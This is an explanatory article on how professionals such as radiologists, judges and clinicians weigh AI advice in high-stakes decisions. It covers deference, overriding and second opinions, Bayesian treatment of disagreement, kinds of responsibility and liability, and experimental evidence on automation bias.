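# Experts who judge AI advice in high-stakes decisions: responsibility, liability and social effects

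## Experts who judge AI outputs: roles, terms and possible errors

In AI-advised expert decision-making, an AI system produces a diagnosis, score, flag or recommendation about one case, and a trained professional must accept, change or reject it before it takes effect. Hospitals, courts, child-protection agencies, insurers and armed forces use versions of this arrangement. The professional is the *expert* and the system's output is *AI advice*. An expert *defers* when she adopts the advice because the system gave it, without having reached the same view for her own reasons, and *overrides* the advice when she decides against it. Researchers disagree about when experts should defer and who should be held responsible when a decision causes harm. Most of the evidence comes from medicine, and much of that from radiology.

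### A missed bleed

A 50-year-old arrives in an emergency department with acute neurological symptoms. The doctors need a CT scan of the brain to check for bleeding before they give t-PA, a drug that dissolves clots but can make a bleed far worse. An AI system correctly flags the scan as abnormal, but the radiologist examines the images, sees no bleed and reports none. The patient receives t-PA and suffers irreversible brain damage.

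The patient is fictional, invented for an experiment with mock jurors, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* (2026), but the error is fairly common. *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* (Järlevi, Lindbom and colleagues, 2026) tested three products on 3,902 emergency head scans from a Stockholm hospital. Of the 176 scans that showed a bleed, the first radiologist had missed 24. For each of those 24, at least one product flagged the bleed.

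The radiologist sees the images and the flag, and she controls the report. She may not know how often the system's flags are right at her own hospital. The hospital (the *institution*, or "deployer" in EU law) chose the product and decides how much time she has, whether a colleague rereads the scan, and whether she sees the flag before or after forming a view. The developer trained the model and often sets the threshold at which it raises a flag. The Stockholm team ran all three systems at the vendors' own settings. Developers also control much of what outsiders can learn. Two of the three vendors in the Stockholm study asked for anonymity, citing commercial confidentiality.

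The regulator decides whether the developer may sell the product, based on evidence that may reveal little about how it performs in any particular hospital. All three Stockholm systems had a European CE mark and clearance from the US Food and Drug Administration, yet the share of bleeds they detected ranged from 61% to 90%. The patient bears the harm but controls almost nothing, and often has no say in whether an AI system analyses the scan.

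Even the meaning of the flag depends on the product. *Performance of AI vs radiology residents in the detection of intracranial hemorrhage* (Pedrini, Chrysostomou and colleagues, 2026) tested software from Aidoc at Geneva University Hospitals. The software is sold for triage. It alerts radiologists to suspicious scans so that they can read those first, and the radiologist still makes the diagnosis.

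### The same structure outside medicine

A judge deciding on bail may have a score that estimates how likely the defendant is to reoffend. A child-protection worker may see a risk score after a call about a family, before choosing whether to send an investigator. At a health insurer, a doctor may review a software recommendation to refuse payment for a treatment, and in war an officer may have to approve or reject a target that a system has proposed. In each case somebody else built the system, a third party chose it, and the person with the most to lose does not make the decision. *The Guilty (Silicon) Mind* (2022), a paper on liability in military teams of humans and machines, attributes the failure of a soldier who relies on faulty data partly to the manufacturer's failure to test the machine.

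The fields differ in whether anyone can find out later if the advice was right. A second radiologist can reread a scan the next day, but if a judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody learns what he would have done on release. Findings about how well experts catch errors on scans are therefore hard to apply to bail decisions, because for many detained defendants nobody can tell whether the advice was wrong.

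### Approving, monitoring and setting limits

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, classify the arrangements by what happens if the human does nothing. A human who must contribute before any output takes effect is a gate, usually known as a "human in the loop". For example, a radiologist is a gate if no report leaves the department until she signs it. A human who watches a system and can stop or change what it does is a switch, or a "human on the loop". The system runs by default, so its outputs go out even if that person stops watching.

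People can also control a system in advance by deciding which cases it may handle and within what limits, then revising those limits after seeing the results. In September 2026 the Berlin company Vara announced EU certification for breast screening software built partly on this idea, which reports clearly normal mammograms without a radiologist reading them. A monitoring system tracks cancer detection, recall rates and other signals at each site, and returns the site to full human reading if they move outside set limits. Vara does not expect screening programmes to adopt this in clinical practice immediately. Where they do, people will monitor each site and choose its limits, but no expert in the sense used here will judge the mammograms that the software clears.

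A compulsory signature counts as a gate even when signing has become routine, so a gate does not guarantee oversight. According to Baum and Laux, a person who clicks "approve" without exercising judgement is not overseeing anything. This is called *nominal review*, meaning human sign-off without the time, information or authority to change the result.

The order of events matters as well. The expert may see the advice along with the case, or may record her own judgement first and then see the advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on how people use AI advice, and 20 of them had participants answer first and revise afterwards. The reason is largely one of measurement. Without a first answer, an experimenter cannot tell a participant who deferred from one who would have said the same thing anyway. A hospital that shows its radiologists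 the flag at the outset has the same problem when it later tries to work out what went wrong. (In 20 of the 22 experiments the participants were lay people or crowd workers, which limits what the results can say about radiologists or judges.)

Having experts answer before they see the AI's output only partly protects their independence. Baum and Laux contrast a judge, who weighs a risk score alongside her own legal reasoning, with a surgeon who operates through an augmented-reality display that marks types of tissue. The surgeon could not form the same judgement without the display. They also describe an intensive-care doctor who has used a warning system for so long that its alerts have shaped her sense of which patients are in danger. Hiding an alert from her would not restore the judgement she had before the system was introduced.

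### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Whatever the arrangement, an expert who receives advice on a case can accept or reject it, and the advice can be right or wrong.

| | The AI advice is right | The AI advice is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **The expert accepts it** | Correct acceptance: the system flags a bleed and the radiologist reports it | Over-reliance: the system flags a harmless calcification and she reports a bleed |
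| **The expert rejects it** | Under-reliance: the system flags a bleed and she reports a normal scan | Correct override: the system flags a calcification and she reports a normal scan |

*Over-reliance* is accepting AI advice that is wrong, and *under-reliance* is rejecting AI advice that is right. The radiologist in the opening case under-relied. The absence of a flag can also serve as advice. The Geneva software missed 53 of 331 bleeds, and a radiologist reassured by the lack of a flag would have over-relied in any of those 53 cases. Both terms describe a result, whatever its cause. Automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice while discounting evidence against it, is only one possible cause of over-reliance.

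Researchers fill in the table in different ways. Suppose a radiologist wrongly reads a scan as normal, then sees that the system has also wrongly raised no flag. The older method counts this as over-reliance, although the system did not change her judgement. Raees and Papangelis describe an alternative from 2023 that counts only cases where the person's first judgement and the advice differ. It measures how often people switch from a wrong judgement to correct advice, and how often they keep a correct judgement despite incorrect advice. Ten of the 22 experiments used the older method and ten the newer one, so two papers reporting on "appropriate reliance" may have measured different things.

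A harder problem is that the table uses knowledge the expert did not have. In *In Search of Verifiability* (2023), Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld imagine a person who is right 60% of the time, advised by a system that is right 99.999% of the time. An unsure person would be foolish to reject the advice. Yet if she accepts it in the one case in 100,000 where the system is wrong, the table records over-reliance. They also imagine two loan applicants with identical files, for whom the system gives identical advice. The expert accepts the advice both times, but one applicant repays and the other defaults, so the table puts the two decisions in different cells. Fok and Weld would rather judge the strategy. They consider it appropriate to rely on the system when, given what the person knows at the time, the system can be expected to do better than she would.

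The two hospital studies show how much this matters for missed bleeds. The best of the Stockholm systems, also from Aidoc, flagged 17 of the 24 bleeds that the first reader had missed and raised 39 false alarms across all the scans, so it was right at least 30% of the time when it contradicted a reading of "normal". In Geneva, the software flagged 6 of the 12 bleeds that trainee radiologists had missed and raised 101 false alarms, which gives a figure of about 6%. Another Stockholm system flagged 3 of the 24 missed bleeds and raised 94 false alarms, which gives 3 or 4%.

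A radiologist who wrongly overrides a flag makes the same mistake in all three settings, with the same harm to the patient, but the evidence against her is much stronger in the first. None of these percentages shows whether she acted reasonably, since a 6% chance of a bleed may be enough to justify another look before anyone gives t-PA. They are also averages taken before a human has examined the flagged spot, and Järlevi and colleagues found that many false alarms were artefacts or normal anatomy that a reader could easily dismiss. The radiologists in both studies worked without seeing the AI output, so the figures measure how often the flags were correct but not how radiologists would have responded to them.

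### Four things that "responsible" can mean

If the patient's family asks who is responsible, they may be asking for an explanation. *Answerability* is the duty to explain and justify a decision to those it affects, and the radiologist has it even if her mistake was entirely excusable. *Culpability* means deserving moral blame for a decision or its result. It depends on what she knew, what she could have found out and how much control she had.

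A person is *accountable* when an institution, such as an employer or a licensing board, can examine her conduct and impose consequences. *Liability* is the legal duty to compensate for harm. A person or organization can be liable without having done anything blameworthy, as when a hospital has to pay for an employee's negligence.

The mock-jury experiment shows that one of these can change while another stays the same. According to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, 282 participants read one of two versions of the case. In one, the radiologist read the scan once, after the system had flagged it. In the other, she read it both before and after seeing the flag. She missed the bleed in both versions, and the patient suffered the same injury. Nearly 75% of participants who read the single-reading version found that she had failed in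 her duty of care, compared with 53% of those who read the other.

In many departments, the hospital decides whether radiologists do a second reading. The jurors' view is defensible when the radiologist makes that choice herself, because a second reading is extra care and she deserves credit for it. But a radiologist who follows a single-reading rule she did not write is no more to blame than a colleague whose hospital requires two readings, and on these figures she would face a considerably higher risk of losing in court. She owes the family the same explanation under either rule. The experiment measured opinions about a breach of duty in an invented case, not actual awards of damages.

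### Why keep an expert in the decision

In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) list nine reasons why lawmakers might want a human involved in an automated decision, including slowing the process down and preserving jobs. The debate about experts is mostly about three of them: a human can catch errors, give reasons to the people affected, and be held responsible. Crootof and colleagues complain that policymakers rarely say which of these purposes they have in mind. This matters because an arrangement can serve one purpose and fail the others.

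Catching errors is the most demanding task in practice. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, adopt four conditions for an effective overseer from earlier work. The overseer needs the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over her own conduct (for instance, not being exhausted) and motivation to do the job properly. A radiologist with a few seconds per scan fails to meet at least one of these conditions.

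To give reasons, an expert must have her own, because "the system flagged it" gives a defendant or a patient nothing to dispute. People want someone to hold responsible partly because they worry about a *responsibility gap*, where it seems someone should be responsible for a harm but no one meets the conditions for responsibility. Having someone to hold responsible is the easiest of the three purposes to satisfy formally, because an expert whose review is nominal and catches no errors can still be named in a complaint.

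Whether an expert's judgement reduces errors varies by hospital and product. In Geneva the trainees caught 96% of bleeds and the software 84%, and the trainees raised far fewer false alarms. In Stockholm the best system caught 90% and the first reader 86%, though the system raised 39 false alarms to the reader's 21. The Geneva figures make a strong case for letting the radiologist overrule the software whenever they disagree, but the case is much weaker on the Stockholm figures.

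## When an expert should defer to an AI system

A radiologist who sees no bleed where an AI system has flagged one could adopt the system's answer, keep her own, or ask a colleague. Each option has defenders as a general policy. In *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026) call these the deference, overruling and second-opinion approaches, and argue that none suits every disagreement.

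### Deferring to the more accurate source

The philosophers Bjerring and Busch (2021), in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, base the case for deference on the way doctors already defer to specialists. A general practitioner who is unsure how to read an MRI scan should adopt a specialist's opinion, because the specialist knows more, makes fewer mistakes and predicts better. If an AI system outperforms the specialist in all these respects, then by the same reasoning she should adopt the system's verdict.

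Bjerring and Busch limit this duty to systems that really are superior, which they assume for the sake of argument and expect of future systems. They also allow other considerations to outweigh it, such as a patient's right to refuse AI-assisted care or a doctor's practical know-how. Pozzi and colleagues object that this treats know-how as an *excuse* for departing from the system's recommendation, so the doctor has to justify herself and her trained eye ranks below the system's output from the start. The objection has force if the system has not been shown to be better, but if it has, it is hard to see why a doctor who departs from its advice should not have to give a reason.

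Pozzi and colleagues find a milder version in a 2020 work by Thomas Grote and Philipp Berens. In their example, a dermatologist and a system classify a skin lesion differently, with similar confidence, and the dermatologist cannot find out how the algorithm reached its answer. Grote and Berens admit that she will struggle to decide how much weight to give it, but they think deferring would be reasonable because the developers probably trained and validated the system on the opinions of several experts. This version does not require the system to be superior, but it does require those experts to have made different mistakes, since a system that learns from their labels can also learn any error they share.

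Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, distinguishes two things "deferring" can mean. In the view he calls AI preemptionism, the output of a proven system should *replace* the expert's own reasons. The argument for this view, which comes from earlier philosophy about human authorities, is that mixing your own opinion with that of a reliably better source risks making you less accurate. Lange prefers a total evidence view, in which the expert combines the output, as one more and often strong reason, with their own.

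His working rule is to defer by default to a system with a well-established advantage, and to hold back in four situations:

- the case lies outside the domain in which researchers have validated the system;
- there is evidence of bias or recurring errors;
- a comparably reliable human or AI system disagrees;
- the expert has reasons of her own that the system plausibly did not take into account.

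The default does not apply to a radiologist who is about as accurate as the system, because the system has no advantage over her. Lange accepts that few current systems would qualify, though he thinks some narrow medical imaging tools come close.

### Rejecting what one cannot verify

The case for overruling an AI system starts from the expert's responsibility for the decision. She cannot answer for a conclusion that she has no means of checking, so she must be free to reject it. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to disregard, override or reverse its output. The World Health Organization and the American Medical Association have issued similar guidance. In *German medical students´ views regarding artificial intelligence in medicine*, 82.5% of the 833 students surveyed said that the physician's judgement should prevail over a conflicting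 result from a well-tested and accurate algorithm.

Pozzi and colleagues point out that these provisions give the expert a power without specifying when she should use it. Under one international guideline, humans should overrule predictions "when necessary", so a doctor could reject a reliable algorithm simply because she dislikes algorithms. They cite a 2015 rollercoaster accident at Alton Towers, a British theme park, in which five people were seriously injured after a human overruled a computerised safety system. Pozzi and colleagues know of little documentation of similar incidents with medical AI, and think researchers have neglected the question.

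Making verification the test raises another problem, because an AI system is most useful to a radiologist when it detects something she cannot see. If she rejected every flag she could not confirm by eye, she would miss any bleed she still could not see after the system had pointed to it. The responsibility argument shows that she needs the power to overrule the system, but she also needs a way to judge flags she cannot verify.

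### Asking another physician

*Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement* (Kempt and Nagel, 2021) proposes a "rule of disagreement". The physician makes her own diagnosis, and then an AI system produces one from the same evidence. She may go ahead if the two match, but must get a second opinion from another physician if they conflict.

Kempt and Nagel's argument has three premises. A physician must justify departing from a competent second opinion, but has no reason to suspect a mistake when that opinion matches hers. Two physicians who disagree can discuss their reasons and either settle the matter or find that they need more evidence. A physician cannot do this with an AI system, because her arguments will not change its output. If she adjusts its settings until its output matches her opinion, it no longer provides a check on her judgment. Kempt and Nagel conclude that only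 another physician can resolve the conflict between her and the system and share responsibility for the result.

Kempt and Nagel support the rule with an analogy. A physician asks a colleague with an excellent record for a second opinion. He disagrees with her but dies in an accident before they can discuss it. Kempt and Nagel say that we would not let her simply adopt his diagnosis, since he can no longer bear responsibility for it. That seems right if she can ask a third physician. But his death doesn't make his opinion weaker evidence, and if nobody else were available, she would be reckless to ignore it. Kempt and Nagel make a similar concession about AI, writing that where there are no doctors, the need for medical care outweighs the worry about responsibility.

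The rule also depends on the physician making her diagnosis before she sees the system's answer. In a shorter piece, *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions*, Kempt and Nagel worry that she might look at the answer first and then construct a diagnosis to fit it. They suggest two remedies: professional ethics, and systems that respond only after she has committed to a diagnosis.

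Pozzi and colleagues add that an emergency may leave no time for another opinion, and that the second physician may disagree with both the first physician and the system. The two physicians can exchange reasons, but neither learns why the system flagged the scan. The second physician can offer a fresh reading, whose value depends on how likely the first reading is to be wrong.

### How likely is the bleed?

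An example with invented numbers shows how far probability can settle whether a radiologist should defer to an AI system. Of 10,000 patients, 1,000 have a bleed, so the chance of a bleed is 10% before anyone looks at a patient's scan. The system detects 95% of bleeds (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 90% of scans without one (its specificity). The radiologist detects 90% of bleeds and correctly clears 95% of scans without one. Assume for now that their errors are independent given the truth, so she is equally likely to miss a bleed whether or not the system detects it, and equally likely to raise a false alarm whether or not the system does.

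The strength of each finding is its *likelihood ratio*, which compares how often the finding occurs in patients with a bleed and in patients without. The system flags 95% of bleeds and 10% of other scans, so a flag has a ratio of 9.5. The radiologist passes 10% of bleeds and 95% of other scans, so a normal reading has a ratio of about 0.105. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, multiplies the starting odds by both ratios:

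1/9 × 9.5 × 0.105 ≈ 1/9

Odds of 1 to 9 are a chance of 10%, the same as at the start, because the flag and the normal reading cancel out. Counting patients gives the same answer. Of the 950 scans that the system flags and the radiologist reads as normal, 95 (10%) have a bleed and 855 do not.

The flag still raised the chance of a bleed more than eightfold, from 1.2% on her normal reading alone to about 10%. There is probably no bleed, so she should not report one merely because the system flagged it. But a 10% chance is high for a patient who is about to receive the clot-dissolving drug t-PA.

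If a second radiologist, equally accurate and with independent errors, reads the scan and sees no bleed, the chance of a bleed falls from 10% to 1.2%. If he sees one, it rises to 67%. He detects 90% of bleeds, so he will find a missed bleed in about 9 of every 100 such scans. His reading is worth having if missing a bleed is more than about 11 times as bad as doing the second reading, counting his false alarms and the delay to a treatment that works better the sooner it starts. Without the flag, missing a bleed would have to be about 96 times as bad, so between those two ratios the second reading is worth having only because of the flag.

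With a much more accurate system, one with a sensitivity and specificity of 99%, the same disagreement leaves a 54% chance of a bleed. If the radiologist has to report one verdict or the other, she should now report a bleed that she cannot see. Whichever way the two disagree, the system is more likely to be right, so the preemptionist is correct about the yes-or-no verdict. But the radiologist's normal reading still carries information, because it lowers the chance of a bleed from 92%, based on the flag alone, to 54%. A doctor deciding whether to order another test would want to know that, so the total evidence view does better for that decision.

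Weighing all the evidence works better than simply deferring to the AI system if the expert can combine that evidence competently, which is a large assumption. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) describes an experiment in which radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight and ignored the overlap between those predictions and what they already knew. Experts who combine evidence badly enough may make fewer errors if they simply defer to a superior system.

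### When both make the same mistakes

The assumption of independent errors is often doubtful, because the radiologist and the system examine the same images and either can easily miss a faint bleed close to the skull. If their errors were independent, she would miss 5 of the 50 bleeds that the system misses, and 45 of her 450 false alarms would fall on scans that the system also flags. Suppose instead that she misses 40 of those 50 bleeds, or that 360 of her false alarms fall on scans that the system also flags. Neither change affects the overall accuracy of the radiologist or the system. The table shows the chance of a bleed in each case.

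| Errors that overlap | System flags a bleed, radiologist sees none | Neither finds a bleed | Both find a bleed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond chance | 10% | 0.06% | 95% |
| Missed bleeds | 6.6% | 0.5% | 95% |
| False alarms | 15% | 0.06% | 70% |
| Both kinds | 10% | 0.5% | 71% |

When an expert and an AI system make the same kinds of errors, a flag they disagree about can become more or less credible, depending on the kind of error, and the two effects can cancel out. Shared errors do more to make their agreement unreliable. When both miss the same bleeds, a scan that both have passed is eight times as likely to contain one.

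Jongsma and Sand (2022), in *Agree to disagree*, make a philosophical version of this point against the rule of disagreement. Two experts can reach the same conclusion for different reasons, or by coincidence, and both can be wrong. Physicians find this out by asking each other for reasons, but they cannot ask the AI system. A physician therefore has to justify treating the system's agreement as confirmation, just as she has to justify going against its output. Jongsma and Sand infer that the rule, applied consistently, would require another physician even when the first physician and the system agree. Diagnosis would then take longer than it did before the system was introduced, which they regard as a considerable reason to reject the rule.

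In the invented example, if errors are independent, Kempt and Nagel's version sends 1,400 of the 10,000 scans to a second physician, and the consistent version sends all of them. Jongsma and Sand are right that agreement is weaker evidence than Kempt and Nagel suppose. Of the 100 bleeds that the radiologist misses, Kempt and Nagel's version sends 95 to a colleague if errors are independent, but only 60 if the misses overlap. Jongsma and Sand's inference about workload is weaker. Agreement may need justification as much as disagreement does, yet not need as much checking in every case, because a 0.5% chance of a bleed calls for less work than a 10% chance. A hospital can also justify relying on agreement for many scans at once, by having radiologists reread a sample of the scans on which human and system agreed and count the bleeds that both missed.

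Agreement is worth even less if one party has just repeated the other. *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (2025) studies AI agents that discuss medical cases with each other. It advises clinicians to count a later agent's agreement as assurance only if that agent has gone back to the source material and contributed something new. A radiologist who sees the AI's flag first and then glances at the marked spot hardly meets that condition.

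Overlap also affects whether a hospital should give its experts the advice at all. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models a person who combines her own information with an AI recommendation. The benefit of the advice is the value of what it adds to her knowledge, minus a penalty for using it badly. For an ideal reasoner the penalty is zero, so additional information never harms her. But a real doctor who doesn't realise that the recommendation already reflects a test result may count that result twice and become too confident.

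In Amin and colleagues' model, people always treat the advice as independent of what they know. If the advice overlaps little with their knowledge, it helps them anyway. With moderate overlap, a weak system makes their decisions worse, and the institution should withhold its advice until the system improves. With high overlap, the institution should never combine the two, and people should decide alone until the system is good enough to replace them. Amin and colleagues conclude that automation eventually becomes the better choice as systems improve, provided that people never learn to use the advice better. That condition may not hold, since a hospital could tell its doctors which information the system has already used.

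An institution can measure most of this. According to *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026), which models the same problem, it needs the human's assessments without AI, the system's own assessments, the human's assessments with AI, and the truth. The Stockholm and Geneva studies had all of these except the assisted readings, so they could count correct flags without assuming that the errors were independent.

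### Broken legs

Accuracy figures describe a class of cases, and an expert may know something that sets one case apart. In the standard example, which the psychologist Paul Meehl gave in the 1950s, a formula predicts that a professor will go to the cinema tonight. Someone who knows that the professor has just broken his leg should disregard the formula, however good its record. Meehl meant this as a rare exception, and he spent much of his career arguing that formulas predict better than clinicians.

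The broken leg is a convincing reason because it is a plain fact that greatly affects the outcome and that the formula does not include. A radiologist can have an equally good reason, for example when the flagged spot appears, unchanged, on a scan from six months ago and the system analysed only today's images. Such a spot is almost certainly a calcification. If an unchanged spot is 50 times as common among false alarms as among real bleeds, the chance of a bleed falls from 10% to 0.2%. A vague feeling that the patient does not look like someone with a bleed is a much weaker reason. With a likelihood ratio of 0.8, it would reduce the chance only from 10% to 8%. If the feeling had already influenced the radiologist's reading of the scan, she should not count it again.

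Lange's exception for reasons that the system plausibly did not take into account covers the old scan. Read loosely, it also covers the feeling, and most experts can find something about a case that the system left out. The exception should therefore also require that the omitted information would change the probability enough to change the decision.

Information that only the expert has can still be very valuable. Bjerring and Busch mention a study of retinal disease in which the gap between an AI system and clinicians narrowed considerably once the clinicians had the patient histories and notes they normally use. They set this aside by assuming that future systems will have more information than any human expert. That assumption is plausible for medical records but less so for what a child-protection worker notices in a family's kitchen. However, the worker may never learn whether what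 she noticed predicted anything, so she has little chance to find out which of her observations were good reasons to override the system.

### Disagreements about treatment

So far the disagreement has been about a fact, whether there is a bleed. Pozzi and colleagues think the debate has focused too much on such diagnoses. Their example is a 75-year-old with chronic kidney disease and a history of gastrointestinal bleeding, who arrives at an emergency department with sudden breathlessness, mild chest pain and a fast heartbeat. A CT scan shows a small pulmonary embolism, a clot in one of the lung's smaller arteries. Untreated acute embolism can kill up to 30% of patients, but clots this small may not always need treatment, and blood thinners can cause serious bleeding. Clinical guidelines do not settle what to do in this case.

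A fictional AI system called PE-TER recommends a full dose of blood thinners for a patient. PE-TER performs about as well as human clinicians and has been in routine use for more than five years. Dr Parker, an experienced clinician, would give no drugs and monitor the patient closely. The patient seems stable to her and is worried about taking blood thinners again after bad experiences with them.

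Parker and PE-TER both accept that there is a clot, but they may be using different evidence about the patient. Pozzi and colleagues imagine that PE-TER compares the patient with others who were stable and otherwise healthy, and who did best on the full dose. This patient has kidney disease and a history of bleeding. If PE-TER's comparison ignored those facts, Parker has relevant evidence that the system lacks (a "broken leg") and should override the recommendation. If PE-TER included them, it and Parker may differ on how much they raise the risk, and better data could in principle show who is right.

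Parker and PE-TER might also agree on every risk and still recommend different treatments. Suppose both predict that, among 100 patients like this one, the full dose would prevent three dangerous clots and cause four serious bleeds. The full dose then makes sense only for a patient who considers a dangerous clot more than a third worse than a serious bleed. Pozzi and colleagues observe that the same aversion to risk could lead to either recommendation, depending on which risk is being avoided. PE-TER's accuracy doesn't make it an authority on how much each outcome should count, so Bjerring and Busch's argument cannot require Parker to defer on that point. Parker shouldn't simply substitute her own preference either, because the patient's view of the two dangers should count most. To form that view, the patient has to know about the clot and the options.

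None of the three policies fits this case well. Deferring to PE-TER would ignore the patient's worries, while overruling it could discard whatever it had detected in thousands of earlier cases. A second physician would take time to consult and might suggest a third treatment, such as drugs that dissolve the clot. Pozzi and colleagues would rather treat the disagreement as a warning that the case is uncertain. Parker might then reconsider, gather more evidence, repeat a test, change a dose or refer the patient to another specialist. In their example, she settles on a short course of blood thinners.

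A compromise of this kind is justified only if it is better for the patient than either of the two recommendations. If the clot is harmless, even a short course of treatment exposes the patient to a risk of bleeding for no benefit, and if the clot is dangerous, a short course may be too little.

Pozzi and colleagues conclude that no standard protocol should govern every kind of disagreement. This is persuasive for treatment decisions like Parker's. Where the dispute is about a fact and the consequences of error are clear, a department can reasonably adopt a narrower rule, such as a second reading for every unresolved flag on a candidate for t-PA. TORCH's *Embracing Human-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, an account of a discussion at the University of Oxford, describes a case closer to this type. A 68-year-old's symptoms might come from a severe heart condition or a less urgent stomach or bowel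 problem. The doctor thinks the less urgent problem is more likely and would send the patient home with a follow-up appointment, while the system gives a high probability of a cardiac event and recommends immediate admission. Heart tests can provide strong evidence about which of them is right.

Bail decisions combine the two kinds of question. A score estimates the chance that a defendant will reoffend, but it cannot determine how high that chance must be to justify jail. A judge might therefore have good reason to defer on the estimate and none to defer on the detention. (Whether the defendant has a claim to a human decision, however accurate the score, is a separate issue.)

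### Deferring without seeing the reasons

Many AI systems are opaque, meaning that nobody, including the developers, can usefully explain why a particular scan produced a particular output. Holm (2023) contrasts two views of when a clinician may use such an output. Under the Validation View, clinicians may use it if the system has passed established tests of safety and reliability. Under the Explanation View, which Holm defends, they must have access to an explanation of why the system produced it.

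The Validation View fits much of what doctors already do. They accept specialists' opinions without following all the reasoning, rely on blood tests whose chemistry they could not explain, and prescribe some drugs whose mechanism nobody knows. Bjerring and Busch reply that these cases differ from opaque AI. Someone can explain how the blood test works, and a doctor prescribing an unexplained drug can at least learn who took part in the trials and how researchers measured the effect. A deep learning system may combine thousands of variables in a way no one understands.

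The reply only partly succeeds. A doctor is justified in believing today's blood result mainly because of the test's record, and a distant chemist's understanding adds little. Hospitals and developers can also publish the same facts about an AI system that researchers publish about a drug, including which patients they tested it on and how often it was wrong. Kempt and Nagel doubt that a track record can settle a particular disagreement, because it is a general argument about the source. But the bleed calculation used only track records and the starting probability, and it still determined when a second look was worthwhile. An expert who cannot inspect a system's reasons can therefore be justified in believing its output.

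Opacity takes away some of the protection that an expert has with a human specialist. She can ask a colleague whether he saw last year's scan, and so learn whether it is new information that could change his conclusion or evidence he has already considered. She may also hear him hesitate. Lange points out that AI systems lack such signs of doubt, so a user may get no warning that a case is unusual. A good average record gives her little reason to defer if the system performs badly for the group her patient belongs to.

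Methods for explaining AI outputs are of limited help. Some estimate which features of a case most influenced the output. Kempt and Nagel argue that the doctor then interprets those features using her own assumptions, so she ends up with her own reasons rather than the system's. Pozzi and colleagues cite evidence that explanations can create a false sense of justification. For the broken-leg problem, a simple list of the scans and records the system used may be enough. The radiologist could check whether it included the old scan, even if she knew nothing else about how the system worked.

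An expert who defers to a system because of its track record also has little to tell the patient. Bjerring and Busch imagine that a highly accurate system gives a woman called Mary a 92% risk of an aggressive breast cancer. Her doctor may be fully justified in believing the figure. But when Mary asks why *her* risk is so high, he can only say that the system is usually right about people who resemble her in ways he cannot identify. He has good grounds for deferring but cannot give her the explanation that answerability requires. Whether he would be to blame if the figure were wrong is a separate question.

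Before an expert can responsibly defer to a system whose reasons she cannot see, she therefore needs to know how accurate it is on similar cases (preferably at her own institution), what information it used, and how often it makes the same mistakes she does. A radiology department can collect all of this by rereading scans and following up patients. A court cannot do the same for a bail score, because it can check the score only against people whom judges chose to release, and they may differ from the current defendant.

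## How experts actually respond to AI advice

Even an expert who weighed all her evidence correctly would sometimes accept wrong advice and reject right advice, because she cannot know in advance which advice is right. Real experts make both mistakes more often than she would. In some experiments they follow wrong advice on cases they would have judged correctly alone, and in others they ignore systems that are more accurate than they are. Estimates of the size of each problem depend heavily on the baseline researchers use.

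### Automation bias and its causes

Researchers in aviation first described automation bias, the tendency to trust automated advice over contrary evidence. It can lead a radiologist to report a bleed because the software flagged a harmless calcification (an error of *commission*), or to miss a bleed because the software raised no flag (an error of *omission*).

One proposed cause is that people save effort. Once a system has given an answer, they pay less attention to other information and are less likely to look for more, so doctors may skip even a quick check. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of electrocardiograms that a computer had misread as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the misreading in a quarter of cases, and in 10% the patient received unnecessary drugs.

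Heavy workloads might make this worse, but the evidence is mixed. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI estimate. They imposed a time limit on half the images. The AI estimates improved the experts' performance overall, but wrong advice overturned a correct first judgement at a rate of about 7%. Time pressure did not make these reversals more common, but it made the resulting errors larger.

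The experts in that experiment gave the AI estimate almost as much weight as their own first estimate. Rosbach and colleagues call this anchoring, meaning that the advice pulls a person's answer towards it. Averaging two estimates is sensible if they are independent and equally good, so anchoring is not necessarily a mistake. More experienced experts relied on the system less, as did those who had been confident when working alone.

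Language models add another possible cause, because they write fluently and confidently even when they are wrong. NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research, calls this a "fluency trap". Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI-assisted diagnosis, considers the idea plausible but found no study that tested it directly. He also describes an experiment where physicians received the same incorrect advice, attributed either to an AI system or to a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases, so part of what researchers call automation bias may be a general tendency to follow advice.

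### Experiments with wrong advice

The best-known experiment is by Dratsch and colleagues (2023). They gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists believed the ratings came from a new AI product, but the researchers had chosen them. They made the first ten ratings correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 wrong.

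| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists misread most of the mammograms when the suggestion was wrong. These figures compare wrong advice with right advice, not with no advice. The drop of 60 percentage points among inexperienced readers therefore reflects both the lost help of a correct suggestion and the misleading effect of a wrong one.

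A smaller study in Sánchez's review separates the two. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts while researchers tracked their eye movements. For cancers that the system missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. These were errors of omission: with the prompts, readers missed almost half the cancers they would otherwise have found. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because the study had only ten readers and its cases were chosen to include many AI errors.

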